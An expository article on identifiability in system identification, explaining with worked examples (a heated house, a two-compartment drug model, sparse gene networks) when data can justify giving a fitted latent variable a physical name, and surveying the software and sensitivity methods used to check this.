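# When a learned variable is the physical quantity it is named after

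## What a physical name on a learned variable claims

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that the modeller infers from the data instead of observing directly. It may be a fixed parameter, such as the stiffness of a spring, or a state that changes over time, such as the spring's extension. Scientists and machine-learning engineers usually give latent variables physical names like soil moisture, thermal resistance or velocity. The name equates a number in the computer with a quantity in the world, and people then act on the number as though they had measured the quantity. Whether this is justified is largely a question for system identification, the branch of engineering that infers how a system works from records of its inputs and outputs. The same question applies to semantic labels, such as "has wings" on a unit in an image classifier.

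In cell biology, for example, many proteins that carry signals inside a cell become active when a phosphate group attaches to them. A model of the signalling may have one variable for the active form and another for the inactive form, but the antibodies used to detect a protein cannot always distinguish the two, as Wieland, Hauber and colleagues note in *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021). Experiments also typically measure fewer quantities than the model has states. Much of the data is on a relative scale, so the modeller has to estimate a conversion factor too. These difficulties lie in the observation map, the function that turns the state of a system into what the sensors record.

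### Models built to carry names

Physical names are most common in grey-box models, where the modeller takes the equations partly from known science and fits the unknown parts to data. Building physicists use them to describe a house as a few temperatures linked by thermal resistances and heat capacities. They fit the resistances and capacities to temperature and energy readings, and hope to judge the quality of the walls from the fitted values. In *Is stochastic grey-box modelling suited for physical properties estimation of building components*, Deconinck and Roels (2017) asked whether on-site measurements justify that hope.

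A hybrid model is a grey-box model in which a neural network stands for one or more unknown terms. Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2020), in *Identifiability and physical interpretability of hybrid, gray-box models*, built one for the choke, the valve that regulates a petroleum well's flow. They kept established mass and momentum balances and used a network to learn how the valve's flow area depends on its opening. The fitted parameters include the oil density, water density and molar mass of gas in the balances, as well as the network's weights. Oil density has units and a range that an engineer can recognise, but a single weight has neither. The network's output is named flow area, and that name needs as much justification as the name oil density.

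Designers call a model interpretable by design when they intend its structure to give the internal variables their meaning, so that nobody has to explain them afterwards. The physics-guided deep Markov model, one of the methods covered in *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi, 2026), is an example. An ordinary deep Markov model learns a latent state, a rule for how the state evolves and an observation map, all from data, and the state's coordinates need not correspond to anything in particular. In the physics-guided version, the coordinates come from a simplified mechanical model of the physical structure, and the learned parts make up for what that model leaves out.

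Liu and colleagues tested several such models on a benchmark building frame under earthquake loading, using only a few acceleration readings. The physical structure made the latent state easier to interpret but did not guarantee good forecasts. Across the experiments, errors were roughly three to five times larger when a model ran forward on its own than when sensor readings kept correcting it. A model whose coordinates have physical names can therefore match the recorded data closely even when its learned dynamics are inaccurate.

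### McDermott's warning

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", an essay about sloppy thinking in AI, which he believed was damaging the field's credibility (summarized in Paine, 2009). He criticized "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer would like part of a program to do. In the central passage, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and misleads himself most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether one could convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. When a test has "reading comprehension" in its title, people may draw conclusions about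 reading from a high score that the test cannot support.

The remedy also applies to physical models, with one adjustment. "Thermal resistance" is a better-justified name than "UNDERSTAND" because the variable appears in an equation that fixes its units and its effect on everything else. A reader who met it as G0034 could still work out that dividing a temperature difference by it gives a heat flow. The equation therefore settles the variable's role, but not whether the fitted value is the thermal resistance of the actual house's walls.

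### Plausible, unique, true

Someone who gives a fitted number a physical name may be claiming any of three things. The weakest claim is that the value is plausible, meaning that it would not surprise an expert. For example, a fitted efficiency lies between zero and one, or a fitted oil density is close to that of real oil. A stronger claim is that the value is unique, meaning that no other value fits the data under the model's equations. The strongest claim is that the value is true, meaning that it is the actual physical quantity that a good independent instrument would measure.

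A parameter can have a unique best-fit value that differs from the physical quantity it is named after. Suppose a student films a light plastic ball dropped from a balcony and fits its height to the schoolbook formula for free fall, which leaves out air resistance. The film is sharp, and the fit gives an acceleration of 9.3 metres per second squared with a narrow margin of error. That value is plausible, and no other fits the film as well, but the acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8. The fitted value is too low because the formula has no other parameter that can account for drag. The student can notice the error by looking up the right value, but nobody can look up the thermal resistance of a particular house.

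The stronger claims also do not always imply the weaker ones. Data can single out a value that no physicist would accept, such as a negative heat capacity, which is a useful sign that something is wrong with the equations or the measurements. A value can also be true by luck when the data allow many others, but the modeller then has no grounds in the data for believing it.

Published work uses "interpretable" for claims of quite different strength, often weaker than a reader would assume. Hotvedt and colleagues mention a loose general sense in which a model is interpretable if somebody can present it in terms that a human understands. This sense puts no constraint on the values. Their own notion, physical interpretability, requires plausibility: the model's output must behave in line with known physical principles, and any parameter that represents a physical quantity must have a feasible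 value. They report that Deconinck and Roels ask for more, treating identifiability, the property that the data determine the parameters uniquely, as a prerequisite for physical interpretability.

These two positions disagree about regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that pulls each parameter towards a value chosen beforehand. Hotvedt and colleagues conclude from their choke-valve experiment that enough regularisation can keep a model physically interpretable even when its parameters are not identifiable. That is correct by their definition, but their derivation shows that a heavy enough penalty makes the fit return the value chosen beforehand. A feasible value may therefore reflect only what the modeller expected of the well. Wieland and colleagues are more cautious about informative priors, the probabilistic form of regularisation, because they make fitting easier but mask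 the lack of identifiability. They would use such priors only when they are based on real prior knowledge.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in purpose. Hotvedt and colleagues wanted to predict the flow of oil, and they value physical interpretability because interpretable models tend to extrapolate better, are easier to analyse and earn more trust. A building physicist who wants to know the properties of a wall needs the parameter itself, so a plausible value is worth very little if the model could just as well have produced a different plausible one.

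### What data can single out

Data can fail to single out a value for more than one reason. Two models, or two settings of one model's parameters, are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data in every permitted experiment. An experimenter who gains a new sensor, or a new way to disturb the system, may be able to distinguish models that were previously equivalent. *Model structures and structural identifiability* (Whyte, 2020) describes how, in practice, several parameter estimates may match the data about equally well yet give dissimilar predictions of unobserved quantities. This problem can affect a latent variable with a physical name, because the variable is a prediction of an unobserved quantity.

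A parameter is structurally identifiable when unlimited, noise-free data would determine it uniquely, given the model's equations and the choice of what to measure. The concept comes from Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, who asked how much insight into the internal structure of a system one can get from measurements of its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. They paid particular attention to compartmental models, which treat a body, say, as a set of connected vessels with a substance flowing between them. Wieland and colleagues state the modern definition in one line. Write p for the full list of parameters, pᵢ for one of them, and y(p) for the outputs that the model predicts. Then pᵢ is globally structurally identifiable if, for any two settings p and p′,

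y(p) = y(p′) ⇒ pᵢ = p′ᵢ

In words, two settings that give the same outputs must have the same value of that parameter. If the condition holds only among settings close to p, the parameter is locally identifiable, and some distant value may fit just as well. The definition does not involve data, so a modeller can often check the condition before anyone collects any.

Where the condition fails, changes in other parameters can cancel out a change in one parameter. The remaining ambiguity is the set of all changes to the latent variables that leave every prediction the same, such as rescaling, reordering or mixing them. For example, suppose a model of blood-sugar regulation has one parameter for the rate at which the pancreas secretes insulin and another for insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly insulin lowers glucose, and the experimenter measures only glucose. If the secretion rate doubles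 and the sensitivity halves, the model can produce the same glucose curve, but the state variable named "insulin concentration" doubles. The ambiguity therefore affects a state as well as the parameters, and the experimenter can't tell from the glucose data which insulin curve to prefer.

An anchor is outside information that removes an ambiguity, such as a known constant, a calibrated sensor or a labelled example. In the glucose model, a calibrated blood test for insulin would rule out the doubling. An easier fix is to set one of the entangled parameters to a convenient value such as 1. The others may then become unique, and the model will pass a formal identifiability test. Wieland and colleagues point out that this usually loses information about the scale of some components. The chosen value is not an anchor because it adds no outside information, so the variables that depend on it keep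 their physical names but don't have established physical units.

Practical identifiability concerns the finite, noisy data at hand. Wieland and colleagues, who complain that the literature has used the term vaguely, call a combination of model and data practically identifiable when the confidence intervals of all the estimated parameters are finite. This criterion is clear but too lenient for engineering. An owner who learns that a boiler's efficiency lies between 0.3 and 0.95 has a finite interval but still cannot decide whether to replace the boiler. For engineering, the estimate has to be accurate enough to make the decision. More data of the same kind can make a parameter identifiable if the problem is only practical, but not if it is structural.

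### A heated house

A house with a heater is simple enough to work through by hand, and all of these questions arise in it. A common grey-box description is

dT/dt = (Ta − T)/(RC) + ηu/C

where T is the indoor temperature and Ta the outdoor temperature, both from thermometers, and u is the fuel power in watts, from the meter. The latent variables are three fixed parameters: the thermal resistance R, the heat capacity C and the heater efficiency η. The equation is a piece of energy bookkeeping. Heat leaks out of the house at (T − Ta)/R watts, the heater delivers ηu watts, and the surplus divided by C is the rate at which the indoor temperature rises.

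An engineer who reads "thermal resistance" expects to learn how well the house is insulated. At 0.005 kelvin per watt, the house would lose 200 watts for each degree that the inside is warmer than the outside, and the engineer would use that figure to judge whether new insulation is likely to pay for itself. "Heat capacity" should be the heat that the building stores per degree. At 20 megajoules per kelvin, the house gives up about 5.6 kilowatt-hours as it cools by one degree, which affects how much heating the owner can shift to hours when energy is cheap. "Heater efficiency" should be the share of the metered fuel power that arrives indoors as heat. A value of 0.6, unlike 0.9, would be a reason to buy a new boiler.

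The names also imply how the variables should respond to changes in the house. If builders insulate the walls, R should rise while C and η stay roughly the same. A new boiler should change only η. Someone who only wants to forecast tomorrow's indoor temperature doesn't need any of this to hold, as long as the forecasts are good. But an owner who can afford to improve either the walls or the boiler needs separate, true values for R and η.

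Each check depends on the one before it. An engineer first asks whether perfect data would determine R, C and η, then whether the actual data do, and then how errors in the equation, or a neural network placed inside it, would affect the estimates. Confirming a value with measurements and interventions from outside the model is worth the expense only if the value has passed all three checks.

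## Check whether perfect data would determine the quantity

An engineer can make the first check with pencil and paper, starting from the model's equations and a list of the quantities to be measured.

### The definition in full

The one-line definition given earlier compares two settings of the parameters. A usable version must also cover the state in which the system starts, which the experimenter often doesn't know. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, writes θ for the parameters, x₀ for the starting state and Φ(θ, x₀) for the output that they produce together. A parameter θᵢ is globally structurally identifiable if, for almost every pair (θ, x₀) and every rival pair (θ\*, x₀\*),

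Φ(θ\*, x₀\*) = Φ(θ, x₀) ⇒ θ\*ᵢ = θᵢ

A parameter is locally identifiable if no nearby value would produce the same output. For the equations that most modellers use, this means that only finitely many values can produce the same output. If a parameter isn't even locally identifiable, a continuous range of values fits equally well. A combination of parameters, such as the product of two, can also be identifiable, and often is when the individual parameters are not.

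The words "almost every" exclude exceptional cases, such as a rate of exactly zero that cuts off part of the model. Starting states can be exceptional too, as when a patient's bloodstream contains none of the drug before the first dose. Alsammani warns that a special value like this zero can change whether perfect data would determine the quantity, in either direction. The modeller has to work out such cases separately.

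### Eliminate what nobody measures

The usual way to test the definition is to differentiate and substitute until the unmeasured states drop out of the equations, because nobody can compare every pair of parameter settings. The result, called an input-output equation, contains only measured quantities and parameters. Its coefficients show which combinations of parameters the data can determine.

Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, illustrate the procedure with two states, of which the experimenter measures only x₁. A dot stands for a rate of change, and two dots for the rate of change of that rate:

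ẋ₁ = −a·x₁ + b·x₂

ẋ₂ = c·x₁ − d·x₂

x₁ can represent the amount of a drug in the blood and x₂ the amount in the tissues. The elimination takes three steps.

1. Rearrange the first equation to express the unmeasured state in measured terms: b·x₂ = ẋ₁ + a·x₁.
2. Differentiate the first equation, which gives ẍ₁ = −a·ẋ₁ + b·ẋ₂, and replace ẋ₂ using the second equation: ẍ₁ = −a·ẋ₁ + bc·x₁ − d·(b·x₂).
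3. Replace b·x₂ with the expression from step 1 and collect terms:

ẍ₁ + (a + d)·ẋ₁ + (ad − bc)·x₁ = 0

Perfect data give x₁, ẋ₁ and ẍ₁ at every moment. The values at two moments normally give two independent equations for the two unknown coefficients, a + d and ad − bc, so the data determine both. They determine nothing else about the rates, because the parameters affect x₁ only through these two numbers. For example, the rates a = 3, d = 1 and bc = 1 give a + d = 4 and ad − bc = 2, and so do a = 2, d = 2 and bc = 2.

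Knowing d from another source makes a and the product bc identifiable, but not b and c separately, because nothing in the measurements sets the scale of x₂. Doubling x₂ throughout, doubling c and halving b leaves x₁ unchanged.

Reading off the coefficients can occasionally mislead, because a single run may not determine them. Alsammani repeats an example in which a state x never changes, and the experimenter measures both x and y = θx + θ². The second formula is already an input-output equation with θ as a coefficient, but if x = 1 and y = 6, then θ may be 2 or −3. A single run produces only one value of x, so it can't separate the coefficients. A second run with a different x would determine θ. This problem is rare in practice. In one benchmark collection that Alsammani cites, every model but one passed a standard test.

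### Two descriptions of one house

The heated house needs no elimination, since the thermometers and the fuel meter already record everything in its equation except the parameters:

dT/dt = (Ta − T)/(RC) + ηu/C

The two coefficients are 1/(RC) and η/C. Perfect data therefore determine only these two numbers, but the engineer wants three values, R, C and η. Nobody can distinguish the following two sets of values using the temperature and fuel records.

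| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal resistance R | 5 K/kW | 10 K/kW |
| Heat capacity C | 4 kWh/K | 2 kWh/K |
| Heater efficiency η | 1 | 0.5 |
| RC | 20 h | 20 h |
| η/C | 0.25 K/kWh | 0.25 K/kWh |
| Heat loss when it is 20 K colder outside | 4 kW | 2 kW |
| Fuel power needed to replace it | 4 kW | 4 kW |

If they start from the same indoor temperature, the two settings always give the same temperatures, whatever the weather and however the owner runs the heater. Yet one describes a leaky house with a perfectly efficient heater, and the other describes a house that loses half as much heat and has a heater that wastes half its fuel. The remaining ambiguity is that R can be multiplied by any positive number if C and η are divided by the same number.

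The settings give different predictions once the house changes. Suppose new insulation raises R by 5 K/kW. Under setting 1, R doubles from 5 to 10 and the fuel needed on that cold day falls from 4 kW to 2 kW. Under setting 2, R rises from 10 to 15 and the fuel falls only to about 2.7 kW. The owner therefore can't work out from the records whether the insulation will pay for itself. Whyte cites a medical case of the same kind, in which two parameter estimates matched a patient's counts of malignant cells equally well but predicted substantially different counts after the patient's exposure to carcinogens fell.

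Knowing the heater's efficiency removes the ambiguity. If the heater is an electric radiator in the room, practically all the metered power arrives as heat, so η = 1. The coefficient η/C then gives C = 4 kWh/K, and RC gives R = 5 K/kW. If we know only that η is between 0.6 and 1, then R, which is 5/η for this house, is between 5 and 8.3 K/kW.

With the heating off, the data determine even less. Setting u = 0 removes the heater's term from the equation, and η with it, so knowing η no longer helps. The data then determine only the product RC, the time the house takes to lose about 63 percent of its temperature difference from outdoors. A heavy, leaky building and a light, well-insulated one can have the same RC and therefore cool at the same rate.

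### A drug with two possible histories

In the house, a continuous range of settings fits. Local identifiability without global identifiability leaves a short list of candidates instead. The standard example is a patient who swallows a dose D of a drug. The drug passes from the gut into the blood at a rate kₐ (absorption), and the body removes it at a rate kₑ (elimination). The drug spreads through an apparent volume V. If the whole dose reaches the blood, the concentration after t hours is

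c(t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Absorption at 1.0 per hour, elimination at 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres give the same curve as absorption at 0.1 per hour, elimination at 1.0 per hour and a volume of 5 litres. Swapping the rates reverses the sign of both differences in the formula, and the smaller volume makes up for the smaller kₐ in the numerator.

Eliminating the unmeasured amount in the gut shows why. The resulting equation has the coefficients kₐ + kₑ and kₐkₑ, which stay the same when the two rates are swapped. Because the dose is known, the initial slope of the curve determines kₐ/V. Clearance, the volume that the body frees of the drug per hour, is kₑV, which equals kₐkₑ divided by kₐ/V, so it is 5 litres per hour in both cases.

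A doctor can therefore trust the name "clearance" but not "elimination rate". The elimination rate matters if the hospital switches from tablets to injections, which bypass the gut. The concentration of an injected drug would halve every 6.9 hours if elimination is slower than absorption, and every 42 minutes if it is faster. A single injection with a few blood samples would show which is true. Knowing which process is faster would also be enough, but it has to be known for this particular drug, because designers of slow-release tablets deliberately make absorption the slower step.

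Alsammani shows with a similar model that identifiability depends on what one measures. The model has blood and tissue compartments, two rates of exchange between them and one rate of elimination. If the experimenter infuses a known amount into the blood and samples the tissue, swapping the values of the elimination rate and the rate of return from tissue to blood leaves the measurements unchanged. Sampling the blood instead makes every parameter globally identifiable, even when the strength of the infusion is unknown. With no infusion and unknown starting amounts, sampling either compartment leaves all three rates non-identifiable.

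### States need the same check

Many physical names refer to states rather than parameters. A state is observable if the measured outputs and known inputs determine it uniquely. This is the same idea as identifiability, and software usually handles the two together by representing a parameter as a state whose rate of change is zero.

The drug example contains an unobservable state in this strict sense. One hour after a 100-milligram dose, 37 milligrams remain in the gut if absorption is fast and 90 milligrams if it is slow. The blood samples fit both cases equally well, so they can't determine which of the two histories a variable named "drug in the gut" should follow.

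*Observable functions of rational ODE models and how to find them* (Demin, Pogudin and Rackauckas, 2026) gives the simplest case of a continuous ambiguity. A quantity x grows at the rate μ₁x, and a sensor records μ₂x. For example, x could be the number of bacteria in a colony, measured with a fluorescent marker of unknown brightness. The data determine the growth rate μ₁ and the product μ₂x, but not x. The modeller can tell how fast the colony grows and by what factor it has grown, but not how many bacteria there are.

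Perfect data can determine a model's parameters without determining every state variable. In the textbook epidemic model, people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered. Alsammani finds that the count of new infections over time determines both the transmission rate and the recovery rate. It doesn't determine the number of recovered people, because new infections in the model don't depend on that number. To calculate it, the modeller would also need to know the population size.

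A model's estimate of a state variable can be far off without affecting the fit at all. Alsammani simulated a model of waterborne diseases such as cholera under two parameter settings. The curves of new infections differed by less than 10⁻¹³, which is computer rounding error, but the share of the population currently infected differed by up to nine percentage points.

### Black-box states have no names of their own

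The ambiguity is widest when the modeller lets an algorithm learn the states from scratch. A black-box linear model has the form

ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where u is the list of inputs, y the list of measurements, x the list of states, and A, B and C are matrices of numbers fitted to data. Choose any invertible matrix T and define new states z = Tx, each of which is a mixture of the old ones. Substituting gives

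ż = TAT⁻¹z + TBu, y = CT⁻¹z

This is another model of the same form, and it predicts the same measurements for every input. The converse is a classical result of control theory. If two such models always predict the same measurements, and neither has more states than it needs, some invertible matrix T turns one into the other. The measurements therefore leave only T undetermined, which has 25 entries for a model with five states.

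The number of states is the same in every version, and so are the eigenvalues of A, which determine how fast disturbances die away and at what frequencies the system oscillates. An engineer can therefore say that a building has one fast and one slow response. But if the true states are the temperatures of the air and of a heavy inner wall, the algorithm may return their sum and difference, or any other pair of mixtures. Calling the second state "wall temperature" because its curve looks smooth would be a guess.

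Physical structure can fix T one piece at a time. If the sensor reads the air temperature and the modeller requires this to be the first state, the first row of T must be (1, 0), and the algorithm can no longer alter that state. The two numbers in the second row remain free, so the second state can still be any mixture that includes some wall temperature. These are the same two degrees of freedom that the four-parameter system above left open.

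If we also know that the heater warms the air and not the wall, the second state can't respond directly to the heater. This rules out any mixture with the air temperature and leaves only the state's scale free. If the wall exchanges heat only with the air, it must settle at the air's temperature, which fixes the scale too. Perfect data would then determine the second state as a temperature in degrees. It therefore passes this check for the name "wall temperature", even though the individual resistances and heat capacities may still be ambiguous.

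### Measuring every state may not be enough

Even a perfect recording of every state may not determine the quantity. For linear systems ẋ = Ax without inputs, mathematicians had proved that one such recording determines almost every matrix A. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) showed that this result doesn't hold for sparse systems, such as gene networks, where most entries of A are zero because most variables don't influence one another directly.

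For example, suppose that nothing in the model influences genes 1 and 2, so their activity stays at 2 and 3 units, and that the activity of gene 3 rises by 1.2 units per hour. Gene 1 could be driving the rise with strength 0.6, gene 2 could be driving it with strength 0.4, or both could be contributing. The recording would be the same in each case, so even with a perfect sensor on every gene in the model, a biologist would have no basis for naming an entry of A "effect of gene 1 on gene 3".

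Casolo and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is unidentifiable from any single recording when each entry of A is zero with probability p and otherwise random. In large systems of n variables, this probability rises sharply from near 0 to near 1 around p = 1 − ln(n)/n. In small systems, it is positive whenever some entries may be zero. For ten variables with p = 0.9, their formula gives at least 91 percent. Real networks can be sparse enough to exceed the threshold. A reference network for the bacterium *E. coli*, with 1,222 genes, has about 99.9 percent zeros, and the threshold for that size is 99.5 percent.

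Casolo and colleagues also tried two popular methods for learning equations from data. SINDy fits the rates of change with a few terms from a list of candidates, and a neural ODE trains a network to produce the rates of change. After discarding fits that failed to reproduce the recordings, they compared the pattern of zeros in each learned matrix with the true pattern. The mismatch generally grew as the systems became sparser, even though both methods favoured simple solutions. The result concerns a single recording of a linear system, made without intervening. An experimenter who can start the system from several states can always recover A, so in the gene example it would help to change the activity of gene 1 and watch gene 3.

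### Software

Elimination by hand is impractical for models with more than a few states, so researchers have written many programs to do it. Rey Barreiro and Villaverde (2023), in *Benchmarking tools for a priori identifiability analysis*, compared 13 of them on 25 test cases from biology. The programs differ mainly in method, which determines the kind of answer the user gets.

Differential algebra automates the elimination procedure. DAISY, the oldest such tool for global identifiability, and the newer StructuralIdentifiability.jl both derive input-output equations and test whether the coefficients determine each parameter. Both can give global answers, but they require equations built from ratios of polynomials, which excludes, for example, an unknown exponent.

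Other programs, such as STRIKE-GOLDD, take the output and its successive derivatives at one instant and test whether every small change in the unknown parameters and states would alter at least one of these numbers. This test determines only local identifiability, so it would not detect the second solution in the drug example. *STRIKE-GOLDD 4.0* (Díaz-Seoane, Rey Barreiro and Villaverde, 2022) reports that the program handles a wide range of models, including those with unmeasured inputs or equations that are not ratios of polynomials, but is slower as a result. SIAN also starts from the derivatives but adds algebra to determine global identifiability.

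A symmetry search looks for a transformation that leaves the output unchanged, like the rescaling of R, C and η. Finding one proves that a parameter is not identifiable and shows exactly what is ambiguous. If the search finds none, the parameters may still not be identifiable, unless it covered every kind of transformation. Norden, Oostwal and colleagues (2025), in *Structure is information*, note that no general method can determine how many symmetries a model has or what type they are.

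| Tool | Method | Answer | Equations it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAISY | elimination | global | ratios of polynomials |
| StructuralIdentifiability.jl | elimination | global, with identifiable combinations | ratios of polynomials |
| SIAN | derivatives and algebra | global | ratios of polynomials |
| STRIKE-GOLDD | derivatives, symmetry search | local | also many others |
| StrucID | numerical sensitivities | local | also many others |

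StrucID uses a more numerical method. It simulates the model at random parameter values and calculates how much each parameter affects the output at many times. If the effects of two parameters are proportional, changes in one can cancel changes in the other. In a 2025 update of the review by Wieland and colleagues, Heinrich and co-workers ran StrucID on sixteen test models and found that it was fast and gave no wrong answers. However, it needs a threshold below which numbers count as zero, and it doesn't produce formulas for the identifiable combinations.

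Heinrich and co-workers conclude that structural identifiability is no longer a bottleneck in modelling, which is fair for small and medium-sized models. In the *SIAN* (2018) benchmark, SIAN took less than a minute on an HIV model that DAISY had not finished after 6,600 minutes. Alsammani timed StructuralIdentifiability.jl at under 0.2 seconds on models with up to five states. But a model's size is a poor guide to running time. In older tests that Alsammani cites, the package took about 400 seconds on a drug model with four states and about 40 seconds on a cell-signalling model with twelve, and it had not finished after more than five hours on one with fifteen.

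Software tools for testing structural identifiability mostly agree. In *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*, Liyanage and colleagues (2025) found that SIAN's results were generally consistent with those of StructuralIdentifiability.jl, although SIAN sometimes gave only a local answer and STRIKE-GOLDD returned no result for some models. They traced most failures of identifiability in epidemic models to unknown starting conditions.

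Several of the fast programs substitute random numbers for symbols, so their answers are correct only with a stated probability, which is 99 percent by default in StructuralIdentifiability.jl. Alsammani recommends backing up each answer with an elementary argument, such as an explicit rescaling that leaves the output unchanged. This also helps catch typing errors. All of the programs assume the user's equations are correct, so a model can pass even if it doesn't describe the actual house.

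### Measure more, anchor or rename

The most direct remedy is to add a sensor that measures something the ambiguity changes. A meter on the boiler's heat output would measure ηu directly, which would determine R, C and η. A second thermometer in the living room would not help, nor would reading the first one every second.

An extra measurement can resolve one ambiguity without resolving another. In Alsammani's model of a virus infecting cells in a patient, measuring only the amount of virus doesn't determine the scale of the cell populations. It also doesn't determine which of two values is the clearance rate of the virus and which is the death rate of infected cells. Counting the uninfected cells determines the scale but leaves the two rates interchangeable. The extra measurement doesn't have to be a continuous record. Alsammani cites a proof that, for one epidemic model with an unknown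 population size, the number of recovered people on a single day is enough.

An anchor, such as the known heater efficiency, can also resolve the ambiguity without a new sensor. It must constrain the ambiguous quantities, and a model may need several anchors. In the two-state system, a known d was one anchor, and a known b or c would have been the other. When only a few candidates remain, knowing which quantity is larger can be enough. Studies of HIV estimated the average life of a virus particle in the blood at about 0.3 days and that of a productively infected cell at 2.2 days, so the modeller knows which of the two interchangeable rates is larger. But an inequality can't resolve a continuous ambiguity. For example, knowing that η is at most 1 shows only that R is at least 5 K/kW.

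If neither a sensor nor an anchor is available, the modeller can rename the variable as the combination that the data do determine. The house records determine RC, a "cooling time" of 20 hours, and 1/(ηR), a "fuel demand" of 0.2 kW per degree. The owner can use the fuel demand to predict the heating bill for a colder winter. The owner cannot tell from either number whether to replace the walls or the boiler, and the new names no longer imply otherwise.

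A combination with a clear meaning can be hard to find. Software may return a long list of complicated formulas when a short list carries the same information. An algorithm from *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) simplifies such lists. In one example, Demin and colleagues reduce seven expressions, with terms of up to the eleventh degree, to four of the second degree. Sometimes even the simplest combination has no useful interpretation, as when the data determine only the sum and product of a virus's clearance rate and a cell's death rate. The honest course is then to report these numbers without a physical name.

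Renaming can also improve predictions. Norden and colleagues fitted a mechanistic model to each recording, then trained a standard classifier on the fitted parameters to sort the recordings into groups, such as healthy and deficient. When the model is unidentifiable, the fitting program returns one of many equivalent settings more or less arbitrarily, so the classifier can receive different inputs for two identical patients. They therefore converted the fitted parameters into identifiable combinations before training.

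One test model describes microbes growing in a tank, where the experimenter measures the microbes but not their food. With ten training examples, the classifier got 28 percent of new cases wrong when it used the raw parameters and 12 percent when it used the combinations. Measuring the food as well brought the error to 10 percent. With 200 examples, using the combinations lowered the error by only about one percentage point, since a classifier with enough data can learn which parameter settings belong together. In a small test on real recordings from twelve people who had taken the drug prednisone, using the combinations cut the number of wrong classifications from four to two.

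## Check whether the available data determine it

The available data may not determine a quantity that perfect data would. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, illustrate this with an object moving around a fixed centre. Under one candidate law, the pull towards the centre falls with the square of the distance, as with gravity. Under the other, it grows in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. If, in suitable units, both laws give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1, and the object starts there with a sideways speed of 1, both produce the same circular orbit with the same timing for ever. A model fitted to a film of this orbit could predict every later frame and still contain the wrong law, and a longer or sharper film would not distinguish the two laws.

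A different start separates the laws. An object released from rest at radius 2 accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the inverse-square law and at 2 under the spring law, and by time 0.4 the predicted radii differ by about 0.138. Suppose that the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The experimenter averages the readings from n releases and picks the law whose prediction is closer. The choice is wrong if the error in the average exceeds half the gap, which has probability

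Φ(−√n · 0.138 / (2 · 0.1))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 24.5 percent after one release and about 1.5 percent after ten. With the circular orbit, it stays at 50 percent however often the experimenter repeats it.

The timing of the reading matters as much as the number of releases. Yuan and Liu calculate that getting the error down to 1 percent takes 179 releases from radius 2 if the experimenter reads the radius at time 0.2, but only three at time 0.6. For a release from radius 1.031, the two laws predict the same radius at time 0.6, so a reading at that time can't distinguish them. Adding a reading at time 0.3 would distinguish them in principle, but the predictions differ so little there that the experiment would need 22,772 releases, which hardly anybody would run.

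Yuan and Liu also prove that, under some technical conditions on the set of candidate laws, an experimenter with a large enough budget can recover the law as accurately as desired exactly when every pair of different laws gives different average readings in at least one permitted experiment. If some pair fails this test, no budget or learning algorithm can reduce the worst-case error below a certain positive level. Even when recovery is possible, it can still require a large budget, and learning an unknown curve requires a much larger one than choosing between two known laws. For a system with one state and no inputs, halving the worst-case error in the curve requires about 32 times the budget if the sensor records the state, and about 8 times if it records the rate of change directly.

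### The sensitivity matrix

Most models have several parameters that can take any value in a range, so there are too many candidates to compare in pairs. An engineer instead calculates how much each reading would change if each parameter changed slightly. These values form the sensitivity matrix, which has one row per reading and one column per parameter.

Take the heated house again, with R = 5 K/kW, C = 4 kWh/K and η = 1. It starts at the outdoor temperature, which stays constant, and the heater then runs at 2 kW. The house warms towards 10 K above outdoors and covers 63 percent of the way in 20 hours. Raising a parameter by 10 percent would change the readings by roughly these amounts:

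| Reading after | R up 10% | C up 10% | η up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | +0.001 K | −0.048 K | +0.049 K |
| 2 hours | +0.005 K | −0.090 K | +0.095 K |
| 20 hours | +0.26 K | −0.37 K | +0.63 K |
| 60 hours | +0.80 K | −0.15 K | +0.95 K |

In every row, the entry for η equals the entry for R minus the entry for C. The matrix therefore has only two independent columns (a rank of two) for three parameters. Further readings would not raise the rank, so even perfect data cannot determine all three of the house's parameters.

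If the heater is an electric radiator, the engineer knows η and can delete its column, which leaves two independent columns for R and C. But the entries for R in the first two hours are tiny. A thermometer accurate to 0.1 K cannot detect a change of 0.005 K, so a technician who heats the house for only two hours learns almost nothing about its insulation.

### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix combines the sensitivities with the noise. If V is the sensitivity matrix and every reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, then

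I = VᵀV / σ²

and the inverse of I gives the approximate variances of the estimates. For the house with the electric radiator and an error of 0.1 K, readings after one and two hours leave a standard error of a factor of about 1.5 in C and of more than 8,000 in R. Readings after 20 and 60 hours determine R to within 1.6 percent and C to within 3.3 percent. The thermometer and the number of readings are the same in both cases.

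With more parameters, the engineer looks at the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of I. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much information the data hold about that combination. If an eigenvalue is zero, some small change in the parameters leaves the readings unchanged. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Think before you fit* that a combination with a large eigenvalue can be well determined even when the individual parameters are not.

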